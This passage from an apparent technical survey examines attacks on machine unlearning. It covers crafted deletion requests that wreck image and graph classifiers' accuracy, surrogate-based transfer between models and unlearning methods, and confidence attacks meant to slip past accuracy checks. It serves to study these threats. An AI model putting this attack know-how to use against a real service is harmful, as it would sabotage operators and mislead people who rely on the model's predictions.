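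In the one-weight model from the white-box discussion, the attacker starts with the record (1, 1.1), whose deletion gives a retained loss of 0.045. Changing $x$ to 1.1 gives a loss of 0.020, and changing it to 0.9 gives 0.072. Dividing the difference of −0.052 by the distance of 0.2 gives an estimated slope of −0.26, close to the exact gradient of −0.27. The attacker can compute this estimate without knowing the weight or the retained record.

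Images are harder because each pair of measurements gives the slope in only one random direction. With $D$ pixel values to adjust, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$. That is 0.006 for ten CIFAR-10 images and 0.002 for 100, so very little of each step is along the gradient. Averaging several estimates gives a direction closer to the gradient but takes more measurements.

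The table shows the accuracy drops on the retain set, in percentage points, over five random starting sets for each size.

| Images in the forget set | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, highest | ImageNet, mean | ImageNet, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.97 | 42.06 | 69.03 | 80.32 |
| 20 | 27.02 | 35.01 | 59.54 | 92.83 |
| 50 | 15.59 | 20.32 | 55.80 | 94.61 |
| 100 | 11.89 | 15.30 | 26.43 | 56.04 |

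Larger requests did less harm on average, but the white-box attack on CIFAR-10 averaged more than 90 points at every size. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of values the attacker must adjust. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has about 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and the attack did more damage on ImageNet. The ImageNet version of the algorithm averages several estimates per step and continues when neither direction raises the loss, which may account for some of the difference.

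The ImageNet results also varied widely. With 50 images, the standard deviation was 45.55 points, which suggests that the attack ruined the model with some starting sets and barely affected it with others.

The best CIFAR-10 result is in doubt. The largest drop in accuracy is 89.6 points in the preprint's text but only 42.06 in its table of detailed results. The abstract's figure of 8.5% test accuracy after the attack fits the larger drop, whereas the table implies about 49%. The abstract of the 2025 ICLR conference version also has 8.5%, which favours 89.6 but does not explain the table's lower numbers. The discrepancy is unresolved, though even a 42-point drop from ten images would be severe.

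An attacker can use this method without owning any training data. Huang and colleagues started from random pixels and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 67.14 points with ten images and 20.89 with 100. When they started from pictures in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, the drops were 30.69 and 8.63. Random pixels oddly did better than genuine training images, which is another reason to suspect that the table understates the attack's effect on CIFAR-10. An operator who looked at the request would easily notice random pixels.

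### Why a real service would rarely allow the measurements

The operator has to report the loss on the retained data and restore the original weights after every trial unlearning. Huang and colleagues timed their ImageNet attack with 1,000 steps and five pairs of measurements per step, which comes to at least 10,000 trial unlearnings for one request. The run took only about 16 minutes with ten images and 37 minutes with 100, because the experimenters controlled both sides and a trial unlearning takes little time. An outsider would have to send the operator thousands of deletion requests.

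If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the retained loss without the operator's figure by calculating the loss on their own labelled records, provided those records resemble the retain set. But the attacker would still need the trial deletions, and the operator would have no reason to undo each one. If the deletions were not undone, the two measurements in a pair would start from different weights, and their difference would mix the effect of the noise pattern with the effect of the previous request.

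The query results therefore apply more to an insider with access to a test copy of the system than to an outsider. They still show that hiding the weights is not enough to stop an attacker who can repeatedly measure the attack's results.

### Rehearsing on a surrogate model

The surrogate route needs no trial deletions on the target. The attacker has to guess several things instead, and each guess can go wrong in its own way:

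1. Gather data similar to the target's training data. The attacker guesses which classes and sources the operator used, because these data stand in for the retain set. If the guess is poor, the attacker optimises the request to damage predictions that the target rarely makes.
2. Train one or more surrogates. The attacker guesses the architecture, the length of training and settings such as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. A wrong guess can give gradients that point in unhelpful directions. If the target returns predictions, the attacker can train the surrogate to imitate them, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did in their backdoor attack. Using several surrogates makes the request less dependent on the peculiarities of one, but every step of the search then takes more computation.
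3. Assume an unlearning method and its settings. A wrong learning rate mainly changes the amount of harm. In the one-weight model, halving the rate reduces the retained loss after deletion of the altered record (0.5, 1.1) from 0.125 to 0.061. A wrong method can make the attack useless, for example if the operator retrains from scratch.
4. Build the request by running a white-box attack on the surrogates. The attacker has to guess when to stop, since a long search may find alterations that work only on those particular models. The surrogates will then show more harm than the target suffers.
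5. Submit the request. The attacker guesses whether the operator will accept altered records and whether it will process them alone or with other people's. A rejected request achieves nothing and may draw attention to the sender.

A bad guess can even help the operator. Suppose the attacker in the one-weight model thinks the retained record's label is 0.8, but it is actually 1.2. They will try to increase the weight, perhaps by submitting (1.3, 1.1), which moves it from 1 to 1.26. The retained loss rises from 0.02 to 0.106 in the rehearsal, but on the target it falls from 0.02 to 0.002 because the weight is now closer to its best value.

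### Why a request can transfer

Whether the target gets better or worse depends on the direction in which the request moves its weights. Suppose the operator takes one small GA step with learning rate $\eta$. Let $a$ be the gradient of the target's loss on the retain set and $r$ the gradient of its loss on the submitted records, both at the target's current weights $\theta^*$. The new weights are $\theta^* + \eta r$, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

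$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta^* + \eta r) - L_{\text{retain}}(\theta^*) \approx \eta \, (a \cdot r)$$

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product $a \cdot r$ is positive and the request raises the retained loss. When they are perpendicular, the request has no first-order effect on that loss, and when they point in opposite directions, the request lowers it.

An attacker with a surrogate calculates the same product from the surrogate's gradients. For example, suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and the target model has two weights and a retain gradient of (1, 0). The attacker gives each request a gradient of length 2 that points along the surrogate's retain gradient. We assume for now that the request has the same gradient on both models.

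| Surrogate's retain gradient | Request's gradient | Predicted rise in loss | Rise on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 0.20 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0.20 | −0.12 |

In the first row, the attacker predicts a loss increase of $0.1 \times (0.8 \times 1.6 + 0.6 \times 1.2) = 0.20$, and the target's loss rises by $0.1 \times 1.6 = 0.16$. All the retain gradients here have length 1, so the share of the predicted harm that reaches the target equals the cosine of the angle between the two models' retain gradients. The attacker predicts 0.20 in all three cases and cannot tell from the surrogate alone which one applies.

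The assumption about the request's gradient is strong, because an altered image may produce a large error on the surrogate and a small one on the target, or may affect different features in each. For the first surrogate in the table, if the request's gradient on the target were (0.5, 1.9) instead of (1.6, 1.2), the loss would rise by only 0.05.

Weight gradients can't be meaningfully compared entry by entry between networks with different architectures, and even networks with the same architecture may store similar features in different places. The dot product avoids this problem because it combines two gradients from the same model into a single number. The attack can therefore transfer between models with dissimilar weights, but the surrogate must correctly predict that the gradients for the request and the retained data have a positive dot product on the target.

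In a classifier, the gradient on a record depends on the model's error on that record and on how each weight affects its output. The gradients on two records have a large positive dot product when the model makes similar errors on both and uses many of the same weights for both. Networks trained on similar images often learn to treat the same images as alike, so a submitted image that interferes with many retained images on one network may also do so on another, though this transfer is not guaranteed.

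The first-order formula also leaves something out. Training makes the gradient of the retained loss small, and when $a$ is close to zero the next term in the expansion matters more:

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2} \, r^{\top} H r$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the retained loss. This term cannot be negative at a minimum of that loss, so a request can do harm without matching any particular retain gradient. Doubling the length of $r$ quadruples the harm, which is greatest when $r$ points in a direction where the loss curves steeply. A request might therefore transfer simply because it has a very large gradient on both models. Neither formula is accurate for updates large enough to destroy a network, and only experiments can measure how much harm transfers in that case.

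### Earlier research on adversarial examples

Researchers had already studied transfer for adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make an existing model give a wrong answer. In 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow showed in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that such inputs can also cause errors in models other than the one used to make them, including models of a different type. An attacker can train a substitute model on the target model's answers, find adversarial examples for the substitute and send them to the target.

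Demontis, Melis and colleagues analysed the reasons in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* in 2019. Suppose the attacker moves an input a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's input gradient. To first order, the target's loss rises by

$$\epsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x L_{\text{target}} \rVert \cos \phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two models' input gradients. A target is more vulnerable when small changes to its inputs have large effects, and transfer is better when the gradients are aligned. They also found that the surrogate matters in another way: if its loss varies erratically from one training run to another, the attacker is more likely to find a change that works only on that surrogate.

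The formula resembles the one for unlearning, but an adversarial example changes only the model's input, while a malicious request changes the weights and can affect everyone's later predictions. The request's pixels must change the gradient that the operator computes, and the resulting update must raise the loss on other data. The same pixel changes can affect two models' predictions similarly but their weight gradients differently. The effect of a request also depends on the operator's unlearning method and learning rate, which play no part in an ordinary adversarial example.

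Poisoning is a closer comparison because it also does harm by changing the model's weights. Demontis and colleagues found that poisoned records transferred best from surrogates regularised about as strongly as the target, whereas adversarial examples transferred best from simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates. This suggests that the best surrogate for fooling a model may not be the best one for attacking its unlearning, although poisoning acts over a full training run and a deletion may take a single step.

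### Over-unlearning through a prediction service

An attacker can also build a request from the target model's ordinary predictions, without measuring the result of any deletion. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* tests this on an operator who holds a test set but none of the training data. The attacker sees only the class probabilities, but owns as many as half of the training images in one class and may alter them before requesting deletion. The paper counts an attack as over-unlearning if accuracy on that class is lower than it would be after deleting the unaltered images.

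The simpler of its two attacks blends each image in the request with a picture from another class, so that the model unlearns some of that class too. When 2,000 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes were blended half and half with cats, accuracy on cats fell by 8.1 points more than after an ordinary request. With 400 aeroplanes, it fell by 1.4 points. The method had no measurable effect on CIFAR-100 or on STL-10, a set of larger pictures in ten classes. Blending aeroplanes with birds, horses or ships at a lower ratio reduced accuracy on those classes by at most 0.2 points.

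The second attack, "pushing", is more effective. The attacker moves each image towards the decision boundary, where the model's predicted label changes. To find the direction, they alter one pixel value at a time, query the current model and record how its probabilities change. In Pushing-I, the attacker submits the last version that the model still labels correctly, and in Pushing-II, the first version it mislabels.

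One possible reason this works is that gradients are larger near the boundary. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the correct class's raw score is the probability of that class minus 1. For an image that the model labels correctly with 99% confidence, this is −0.01. At 50% confidence it is −0.5, which is 50 times as large. The operator's gradients are built from these derivatives, so moving a confidently classified image to the boundary can greatly strengthen the update. The attacker uses distance from the boundary as a stand-in for harm, which avoids the trial deletions of the query route. However, a larger gradient does not necessarily point in the most damaging direction.

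In tests with the first-order method and a VGG network, an older kind of image classifier, *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* reports these accuracy drops over all classes:

| Dataset | Images altered | Pushing-I | Pushing-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
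| STL-10 | 200 | 0.7 | 17.4 |

The attacked class lost far more accuracy than these averages show. With 400 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on aeroplanes fell to about 29.5%, compared with 81.7% after an ordinary request. Aeroplanes make up a tenth of the test set, so this accounts for about 5.2 of the 5.8 points lost overall. With 2,000 images, accuracy on aeroplanes fell to about 2%, and accuracy on other classes fell too. Each CIFAR-100 class is only a hundredth of the test set, so overall accuracy would hardly show even a large drop in one class. In one experiment that altered 200 pictures of apples, the model recognised 2 of the 100 test apples, compared with 54 after an ordinary request.

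The attacker had some control over which wrong label the model gave. When they pushed 2,000 aeroplane images towards the cat class, the updated model labelled 378 of the 1,000 test aeroplanes as cats under Pushing-I and 247 under Pushing-II, compared with five after an ordinary request.

Architecture affected the outcome, with both attacks reducing accuracy more on a VGG network than on a ResNet. With 400 CIFAR-10 images, Pushing-I reduced accuracy by 5.7 points on the VGG and 2.5 on the ResNet, and Pushing-II reduced it by 5.6 and 1.1. In each case the attacker queried the same model they later damaged, so these results compare the vulnerability of two targets and do not measure transfer between them.

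### Requests to delete helpful data

A request that contains altered images works only if the operator accepts them. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, the attacker avoids this condition by preparing the data before training. The attacker contributes a few synthetic images that help the model learn, then asks the operator to delete those images. The attacker needs no access to the target model and does not have to know which unlearning method the operator uses.

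To make the images, the attacker uses dataset condensation, which packs the information in a large dataset into a small one. The algorithm passes real and synthetic images through a network that turns each into a shorter list of features, and adjusts the synthetic images until their average features match those of the real ones:

$$\min_{M} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta} \left\lVert \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} \varphi_\theta(x) - \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \varphi_\theta(m) \right\rVert^2$$

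$T$ is the data the attacker knows, $M$ is the synthetic set, and $\varphi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The algorithm averages over many settings of the weights, which makes it less likely to fit the images to any one network. These networks serve as surrogates, although the attacker never simulates an unlearning step on them. In the main experiments, the attacker made the images with a small convolutional network, and the target was a ResNet-18.

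The table gives the drop in test accuracy for different levels of attacker knowledge. On CIFAR-10, the attacker contributed and deleted ten images per class. MNIST-M contains handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. An attacker who knew none of its images instead used MNIST, the plain version of the digits. For Tiny-ImageNet, the attacker used CIFAR-10 and targeted classes that the two datasets share.

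| Target's data | Training data known | Share deleted | Amnesiac | GA | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 0.2% | 75.76 | 19.60 | 21.94 | 32.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.2% | 75.97 | 17.89 | 20.63 | 25.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 0.2% | 76.63 | 11.43 | 14.13 | 12.32 |
| MNIST-M | None | 0.33% | 11.62 | 23.68 | 24.89 | 28.89 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | None | 1% | 22.00 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 10.67 |

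When the attacker knew only 2% of CIFAR-10 instead of all of it, the attack did about a third to three fifths less damage under GA and the first- and second-order methods. It made almost no difference under amnesiac unlearning, where accuracy still fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing. A poor substitute dataset can weaken the attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the drops were much smaller even though the request covered five times as large a share of the data. Even in the "no knowledge" tests, the attacker knew what the model was for and chose a related dataset with matching classes.

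*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* attributes the harm to the amount of information in the synthetic images. As evidence, it reports that four kinds of network all reached higher accuracy when trained on these images alone than when trained on ordinary ones. But a model can learn a lot from an image without depending on it, since the rest of the training set may contain the same information. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached 89.72% test accuracy without the synthetic images and 89.52% with them. Retraining from scratch after deleting them should therefore do almost no harm. The damage comes from approximate unlearning methods that remove much more than the synthetic images had added.

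## Accuracy attacks sent from one model or unlearning method to another

An attacker who tests a request on a surrogate model can be wrong about the target model, the unlearning method or both. In the notation of the two-level problem, the operator computes $U(\theta^*, F, R)$, while the attacker computes $U'(\theta', F, R')$ with an assumed method $U'$, the surrogate's weights $\theta'$ and a stand-in $R'$ for the retain set. Using the wrong weights gives the attacker a different gradient for every record, while assuming the wrong method leaves the gradients unchanged but misrepresents how the operator uses them. A request can work despite one of these errors but fail because of the other, so it matters which one an experiment tests.

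### From one ResNet-18 to another

Huang and colleagues tested whether the attack transfers between models on CIFAR-10. They trained their own ResNet-18 for 50 epochs, ran the white-box attack on it and sent the resulting requests to the unlearning competition's ResNet-18, whose training details they did not know. The table shows drops in retain-set accuracy, in percentage points, over five forget sets of each size. The last column is the mean drop divided by the mean drop when the attacker has the target model's weights.

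| Images in the forget set | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation | White-box mean | Share of white-box damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.36 | 68.04 | 13.48 | 90.68 | 53% |
| 20 | 29.38 | 37.41 | 7.93 | 93.23 | 32% |
| 50 | 11.63 | 14.24 | 3.39 | 91.92 | 13% |
| 100 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 0.30 | 92.39 | 4% |

With ten images, the target classified only about half of the retain set correctly after the average request, compared with about 96% with 100 images. The mean is the better guide here because an attacker who cannot test requests on the target cannot pick out the most harmful of the five.

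The ten-image result is serious, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target and learned from the same dataset, so the two models differed in little more than their training procedure and its randomness. The test also used only one surrogate and one target, so the standard deviations measure variation between forget sets and don't show how much the result would change with another pair of models. Jasiorski and colleagues found that unlearning harms some models considerably more than others, even without an elaborate attack, which is a reason not to generalise from a single target.

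Huang and colleagues define the accuracy drop as the largest they found over a grid of attack settings, including the step size and number of steps. They do not specify whether they compared these settings on the surrogate or on the target in this test. A real attacker could compare them only on the surrogate, so if Huang and colleagues used the target, the figures overstate what such an attacker would achieve.

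The query attack, which measures the target's loss after trial deletions, lowered accuracy by a mean of 39 points with ten images and 12 with 100. The surrogate attack lowered it more with ten images and less with 100, and it needed no trial deletions. A small request prepared on a surrogate is therefore the more realistic threat, although the doubts about the query results on CIFAR-10 make this comparison uncertain.

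Huang and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker that had none of the training data and used CIFAR-100 pictures or random pixels instead. These runs are not transfer tests, because the attacker still measured the loss of the target model itself. With 20 images, accuracy fell by 26.63 points using CIFAR-100 pictures and 65.31 points using random pixels. With 50 images, it fell by 14.46 and 44.16 points, respectively.

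### Why larger requests transferred less well

Huang and colleagues observe that transfer works better with small forget sets but do not explain why. The number of unlearning steps can't be the reason, since the operator took a single step for every request in the test. Their theorem about linear models doesn't explain it either, because in that setting a larger request does more harm.

One possible explanation is that the attack overfits to the surrogate. A request for 100 images has ten times as many adjustable pixel values as a request for ten, which gives the search more ways to exploit features that only the surrogate has. Huang and colleagues also found that larger forget sets usually needed more and larger attack steps, which gave the search more opportunity to overfit. Even models with the same architecture and training data can differ enough for an overfitted attack to transfer poorly.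 *AMUN* (2025), which introduces an unlearning method based on adversarial examples, trained three ResNet-18s separately on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial examples made for one did not always work on the others.

Averaging may also weaken the attack on a different model. The operator averages the gradients of all the images in the request, so each of 100 images contributes a hundredth of the update. This does not weaken the white-box attack, because the search can make all the gradients push the model in the same harmful direction. On a different model, the gradients may still be large but point in different directions, in which case averaging cancels much of their effect.

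A simple calculation shows how strong the cancellation could be. Suppose that each of $m$ altered images has a gradient of length $q$ on the target and that these gradients are perpendicular to one another. Their average has length

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i \right\rVert = \frac{q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Near a minimum of the retained loss, the harm grows with the square of the update's length, so it is proportional to $q^2/m$. A request ten times as large would then do a tenth of the harm. In the experiment, the mean accuracy drop shrank by a factor of 13 when the forget set grew from ten to 100 images, which is fairly close to the predicted factor of ten. However, the drop in accuracy is not proportional to the increase in loss, and four forget-set sizes are too few to confirm the formula.

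Ordinary requests show a weaker version of the same pattern. After an unaltered request, the model classified on average 97.93% of the retain set correctly when the request contained ten images and 99.36% when it contained 100. Averaging can explain this difference, but overfitting cannot, because no surrogate was involved. The difference in the transfer test is much larger, and overfitting may still account for part of it.

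A few experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Build a request for 100 images on the surrogate, then send the target only ten of them. If averaging is to blame, the ten should do much more damage than the full hundred. If the images overfit the surrogate, they should do little damage in either case. The experimenter should also test the ten on the surrogate, in case the search made each image harmful only as part of the full set.
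- Measure the damage to the target throughout the search. With overfitting, it should rise at first and then fall while the damage to the surrogate continues to grow.
- Build the request on several surrogates at once, as *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* suggests for attacks on a model's confidence. This should help large requests much more if overfitting is the main problem.

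Larger requests can also do more damage, as they did on MNIST-M in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, where the attacker contributes condensed images and later has them deleted. Under GA, accuracy fell by 23.68 points when the request covered 0.33% of the training data, 37.76 at 0.50% and 46.97 at 0.66%. Under the first-order method, the drop grew from 24.89 points at 0.33% to 36.66 at 0.66%.

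The update rules may explain the contrast. The formulas for GA and the first-order method in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* add the gradients instead of averaging them, so a larger request can produce a larger update. The two attacks also differ in many other ways, and the results on Tiny-ImageNet were mixed. Deleting 2% of the data instead of 1% increased the accuracy drop from 6 to 7.33 points under GA but reduced it from 22 to 16 points under amnesiac unlearning.

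### From one unlearning method to another

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the target's weights but assumes the wrong unlearning method. They built requests of 20 CIFAR-10 images for GA, for GA with descent on the retain set, and for GA with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, then sent each request to all three methods. The table shows the largest drop in retain-set accuracy across five forget sets.

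| Method the attacker assumed | Operator uses GA | Operator uses GA with retain-set descent | Operator uses GA with KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 95.12 | 93.52 | 93.75 |
| GA with retain-set descent | 94.20 | 93.55 | 94.01 |
| GA with KL term | 93.52 | 91.30 | 93.07 |

Every accuracy drop is between 91 and 95 points, so guessing the wrong version barely weakened the attack. The small differences mean little, because the preprint reports two different drops for requests built for the KL version and sent to that same version, 93.07 points in this table and 94.01 in another.

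The test is less demanding than it looks because all three methods raise the loss on the forget set in the same way and used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. As in the white-box tests, the operator takes only one step, so the added terms have little effect and the three methods should make nearly the same update.

In the one-weight model, the attack's transfer depends heavily on what the methods have in common. The attacker submits the altered record (0.5, 1.1), and the operator takes one step of size 1. GA moves the weight from 1 to 0.7, which raises the retained loss from 0.02 to 0.125, and the KL version does the same. Adding retain-set descent moves the weight back up by 0.2 and gives a loss of 0.045. Retain-set descent helps more here than in Huang and colleagues' experiment because the one-weight model still has a sizeable error on the retained record. Retraining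 from scratch on that record would reduce the loss to zero, so the request would do no harm.

Reporting maxima can also hide differences. Nearly all retained images are classified correctly after an ordinary request, so no attack can lower accuracy by more than about 99 points. When every combination comes close to that limit, a method that weakens the attack somewhat may look no safer than the others. The highest of five results could also be 94 points even if the other four were much lower. Means at several sizes would be more informative, as would a smaller alteration limit that kept accuracy losses well below 99 points.

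*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* covers a wider range of unlearning methods, and its attacker doesn't have to simulate any of them. The experimenters first tuned each method on ordinary deletions, then used the same settings for the malicious ones. These are the drops in test accuracy, in percentage points, for three datasets when the attacker knows all the training data. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

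| Dataset | Share deleted | Amnesiac | GA | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.17% | 54.71 | 22.95 | 38.84 | 47.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17% | 46.04 | 44.46 | 28.60 | 30.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 44.21 | 21.65 | 27.39 | 21.46 |

All four methods lost at least 21 points of accuracy on every dataset. This is better evidence of transfer between methods than the exchange among the three versions of GA, because amnesiac unlearning and the second-order method calculate their updates quite differently from GA. The results are of little use to an operator choosing a safer method, because GA lost the least accuracy on MNIST but about 16 points more than the first-order method on Fashion-MNIST.

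Repeating the unlearning, which an operator might do to be sure that the data are gone, increased the loss of accuracy. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* reports that repeated unlearning typically lowered accuracy by less than 10 points for ordinary data and by more than 40 points for the condensed images.

### A transfer test on graph networks

In a later accuracy attack, the unlearning method changes and the attacker has no access to the target's weights. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) targets graph neural networks, which classify each node of a network by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Three of the paper's datasets, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, are networks of research papers linked by citations. The fourth, Flickr, is a larger network of images.

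The attacker adds new nodes before training and later requests their deletion, much as someone might open fake accounts on a social network and then close them. They can see the training graph but not the target's architecture, weights or predictions. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate, a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), and use its predictions in place of the labels that the attacker does not know.
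2. Simulate the deletion of the new nodes with one step of GA on the surrogate.
3. Adjust the new nodes' features and links so that this step raises the loss on the unlabelled nodes. A penalty discourages changes that would also raise the loss when somebody else's node is deleted.
4. Keep only the strongest links for each new node, up to a fixed limit.

In the main experiment, the number of new nodes was 5% of the number of original nodes, and each new node had five links. The target was also a two-layer GCN. The operator deleted the nodes with GA or with one of two methods that the attacker had not simulated, GIF and CEU. GIF uses influence functions, which rely on second derivatives of the loss, to estimate the effect of retraining. CEU was designed for deleting links and has theoretical guarantees.

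Zhang and colleagues measure harm as accuracy before the deletion minus accuracy after it, without subtracting the effect of an ordinary request. The table compares their attack with deleting new nodes that have random features. The figures are means over five runs, in percentage points, and a negative number means accuracy rose.

| Unlearning method | New nodes | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr |
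|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | Optimised | 20.6 | 53.2 | 59.1 | 14.6 |
| GIF | Random | −1.2 | −1.6 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| CEU | Optimised | 21.0 | 49.9 | 59.6 | 14.6 |
| CEU | Random | −1.4 | −1.3 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| GA | Optimised | 34.7 | 32.1 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| GA | Random | 31.3 | 25.6 | 12.4 | 1.2 |

The GIF results are the clearest evidence of transfer. The attacker had simulated unlearning with GA, yet the attack lowered accuracy on Citeseer by 53 points under GIF, while unlearning random nodes did not lower it. On Citeseer and Pubmed, the attack did more damage under GIF and CEU than under GA.

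Under GA itself, optimised nodes did only 2 to 7 points more damage than random ones on the three citation networks. CEU was also fragile on Pubmed, where deleting random nodes lowered accuracy by 41 points. Some of the harm in this table therefore comes from unlearning methods that perform badly when almost any kind of new node is deleted. On Flickr, accuracy under GIF fell by a mean of 14.6 points with a standard deviation of 13.8, so the outcome varied greatly between runs.

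Harmful training data do not reliably make harmful deletion requests. Zhang and colleagues also tested three older node-injection attacks that were not designed for unlearning. Under GIF on Citeseer, deleting the injected nodes lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points, though one of the three attacks caused a 24-point fall on Pubmed.

The penalty in the third step makes the attack harder to notice. Deleting a random honest node from the Citeseer model lowered the model's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 73.8 to 65.2 without the penalty, but only to 72.9 with it. The attack was about as damaging either way. Even before they were deleted, however, the new nodes lowered the model's accuracy on Cora from 85.0% to 81.6% in the GIF experiment.

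Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of new nodes from 1% to 9% of the original ones. The damage grew and then levelled off, and their usual 5% was already close to the maximum. Huang and colleagues' model-to-model test showed a sharp decline instead. At least two things could explain the difference. In the graph attack's rehearsal, the attacker adds up the losses on the new nodes instead of averaging them. The new nodes also take part in the target's training, so a larger set has more influence on the model before the attacker requests its removal.

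This is also why the graph results are weak evidence about an attacker who can only send a request. The graph attacker knows the whole training graph and helps to shape the target before sending a request. But the request contains only real training records and would pass a membership check, which Huang and colleagues' altered images might not.

### Changing the architecture

There is less evidence for transfer between architectures. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, the attacker made the images with a small convolutional network and damaged a ResNet-18, so the attack does not need a matching architecture. But the main experiments don't include a comparison with images made on a ResNet-18, which would be needed to tell how much the mismatch reduced the damage.

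Zhang and colleagues used a better design, sending requests built on one GCN to another GCN and to two other graph networks, SGC and GAT. SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear steps between layers, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The main text gives no figures for this comparison, so their detailed results support transfer between unlearning methods more firmly than transfer between architectures.

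A convincing test would also include a white-box attack on each target. Without one, a small accuracy drop could mean either that the request transferred badly or that the target is hard to damage with any attack. Huang and colleagues' experiment includes this baseline, so their results show that a ten-image request kept about half of its strength after transfer. They did not repeat the experiment with a different architecture or on ImageNet. The newer DDPA attack does not fill this gap, because Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both the architecture and the weights.

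In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) found that adversarial examples transfer more readily between models with a lower Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's outputs can change as its inputs change. If the same holds for deletion requests, attacks built on two surrogates with the same architecture could transfer differently because one surrogate is smoother, meaning it has a lower constant. An experimenter who changed the architecture without measuring smoothness might then attribute to architecture a difference that smoothness caused.

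Attacks with other goals have produced some related results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, used surrogates to prepare a backdoor that several unlearning algorithms could activate. For language models, *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that deletion requests transferred between models of the same family, and that better surrogates made the requests more effective.

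## Attacks on a model's confidence

An operator can notice a large fall in accuracy by running a test set after each deletion. An attacker can evade this check by changing the model's confidence in its answers without changing the answers. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* introduced this kind of attack in 2025 with a selection attack. Some of its authors had also worked on the earlier attacks that force a wrong label.

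A model's confidence matters when people use it to decide which predictions to trust. Suppose a clinic uses a model to classify skin lesions and sends every case with less than 80% confidence to a doctor. An attack that makes the model overconfident lets wrong diagnoses through without review, while one that makes it underconfident has doctors review cases that the model had right. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) cites user studies in which people relied more on high-confidence predictions and a few confidently wrong answers were enough to damage trust.

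### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins by the probability of the top class, then compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

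A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine predictions by a model that distinguishes cats, dogs and toads. With five bins of equal width, only three contain any predictions:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
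| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 0.10. An attacker could keep all nine labels but change the confidence to 0.5 for the six correct predictions and to 1 for the three wrong ones. Accuracy would still be 67%, but the ECE would rise to $\frac{6}{9} \times 0.5 + \frac{3}{9} \times 1 = 0.67$. Obadinma and colleagues prove that such an attack on a model with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes cannot raise the ECE above $1 - q/K$, which is 0.78 here.

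ECE also depends on the bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.18 (counting the one at exactly 0.70 in the lower bin). Small differences in ECE between studies therefore mean little unless the studies used the same bins.

### The attack loss

The attacker chooses some victims, which are inputs whose confidence they want to change, and has access to part of the target model's training data. As in the earlier selection attack, each available record gets a weight between 0 and 1 during the search. To make the model underconfident, the attacker looks for a request that minimises

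$$\ell_1 = \sum_v \max\Bigl( p_{\hat{y}_v}(x_v) - \max_{c \neq \hat{y}_v} p_c(x_v), \; 0 \Bigr)$$

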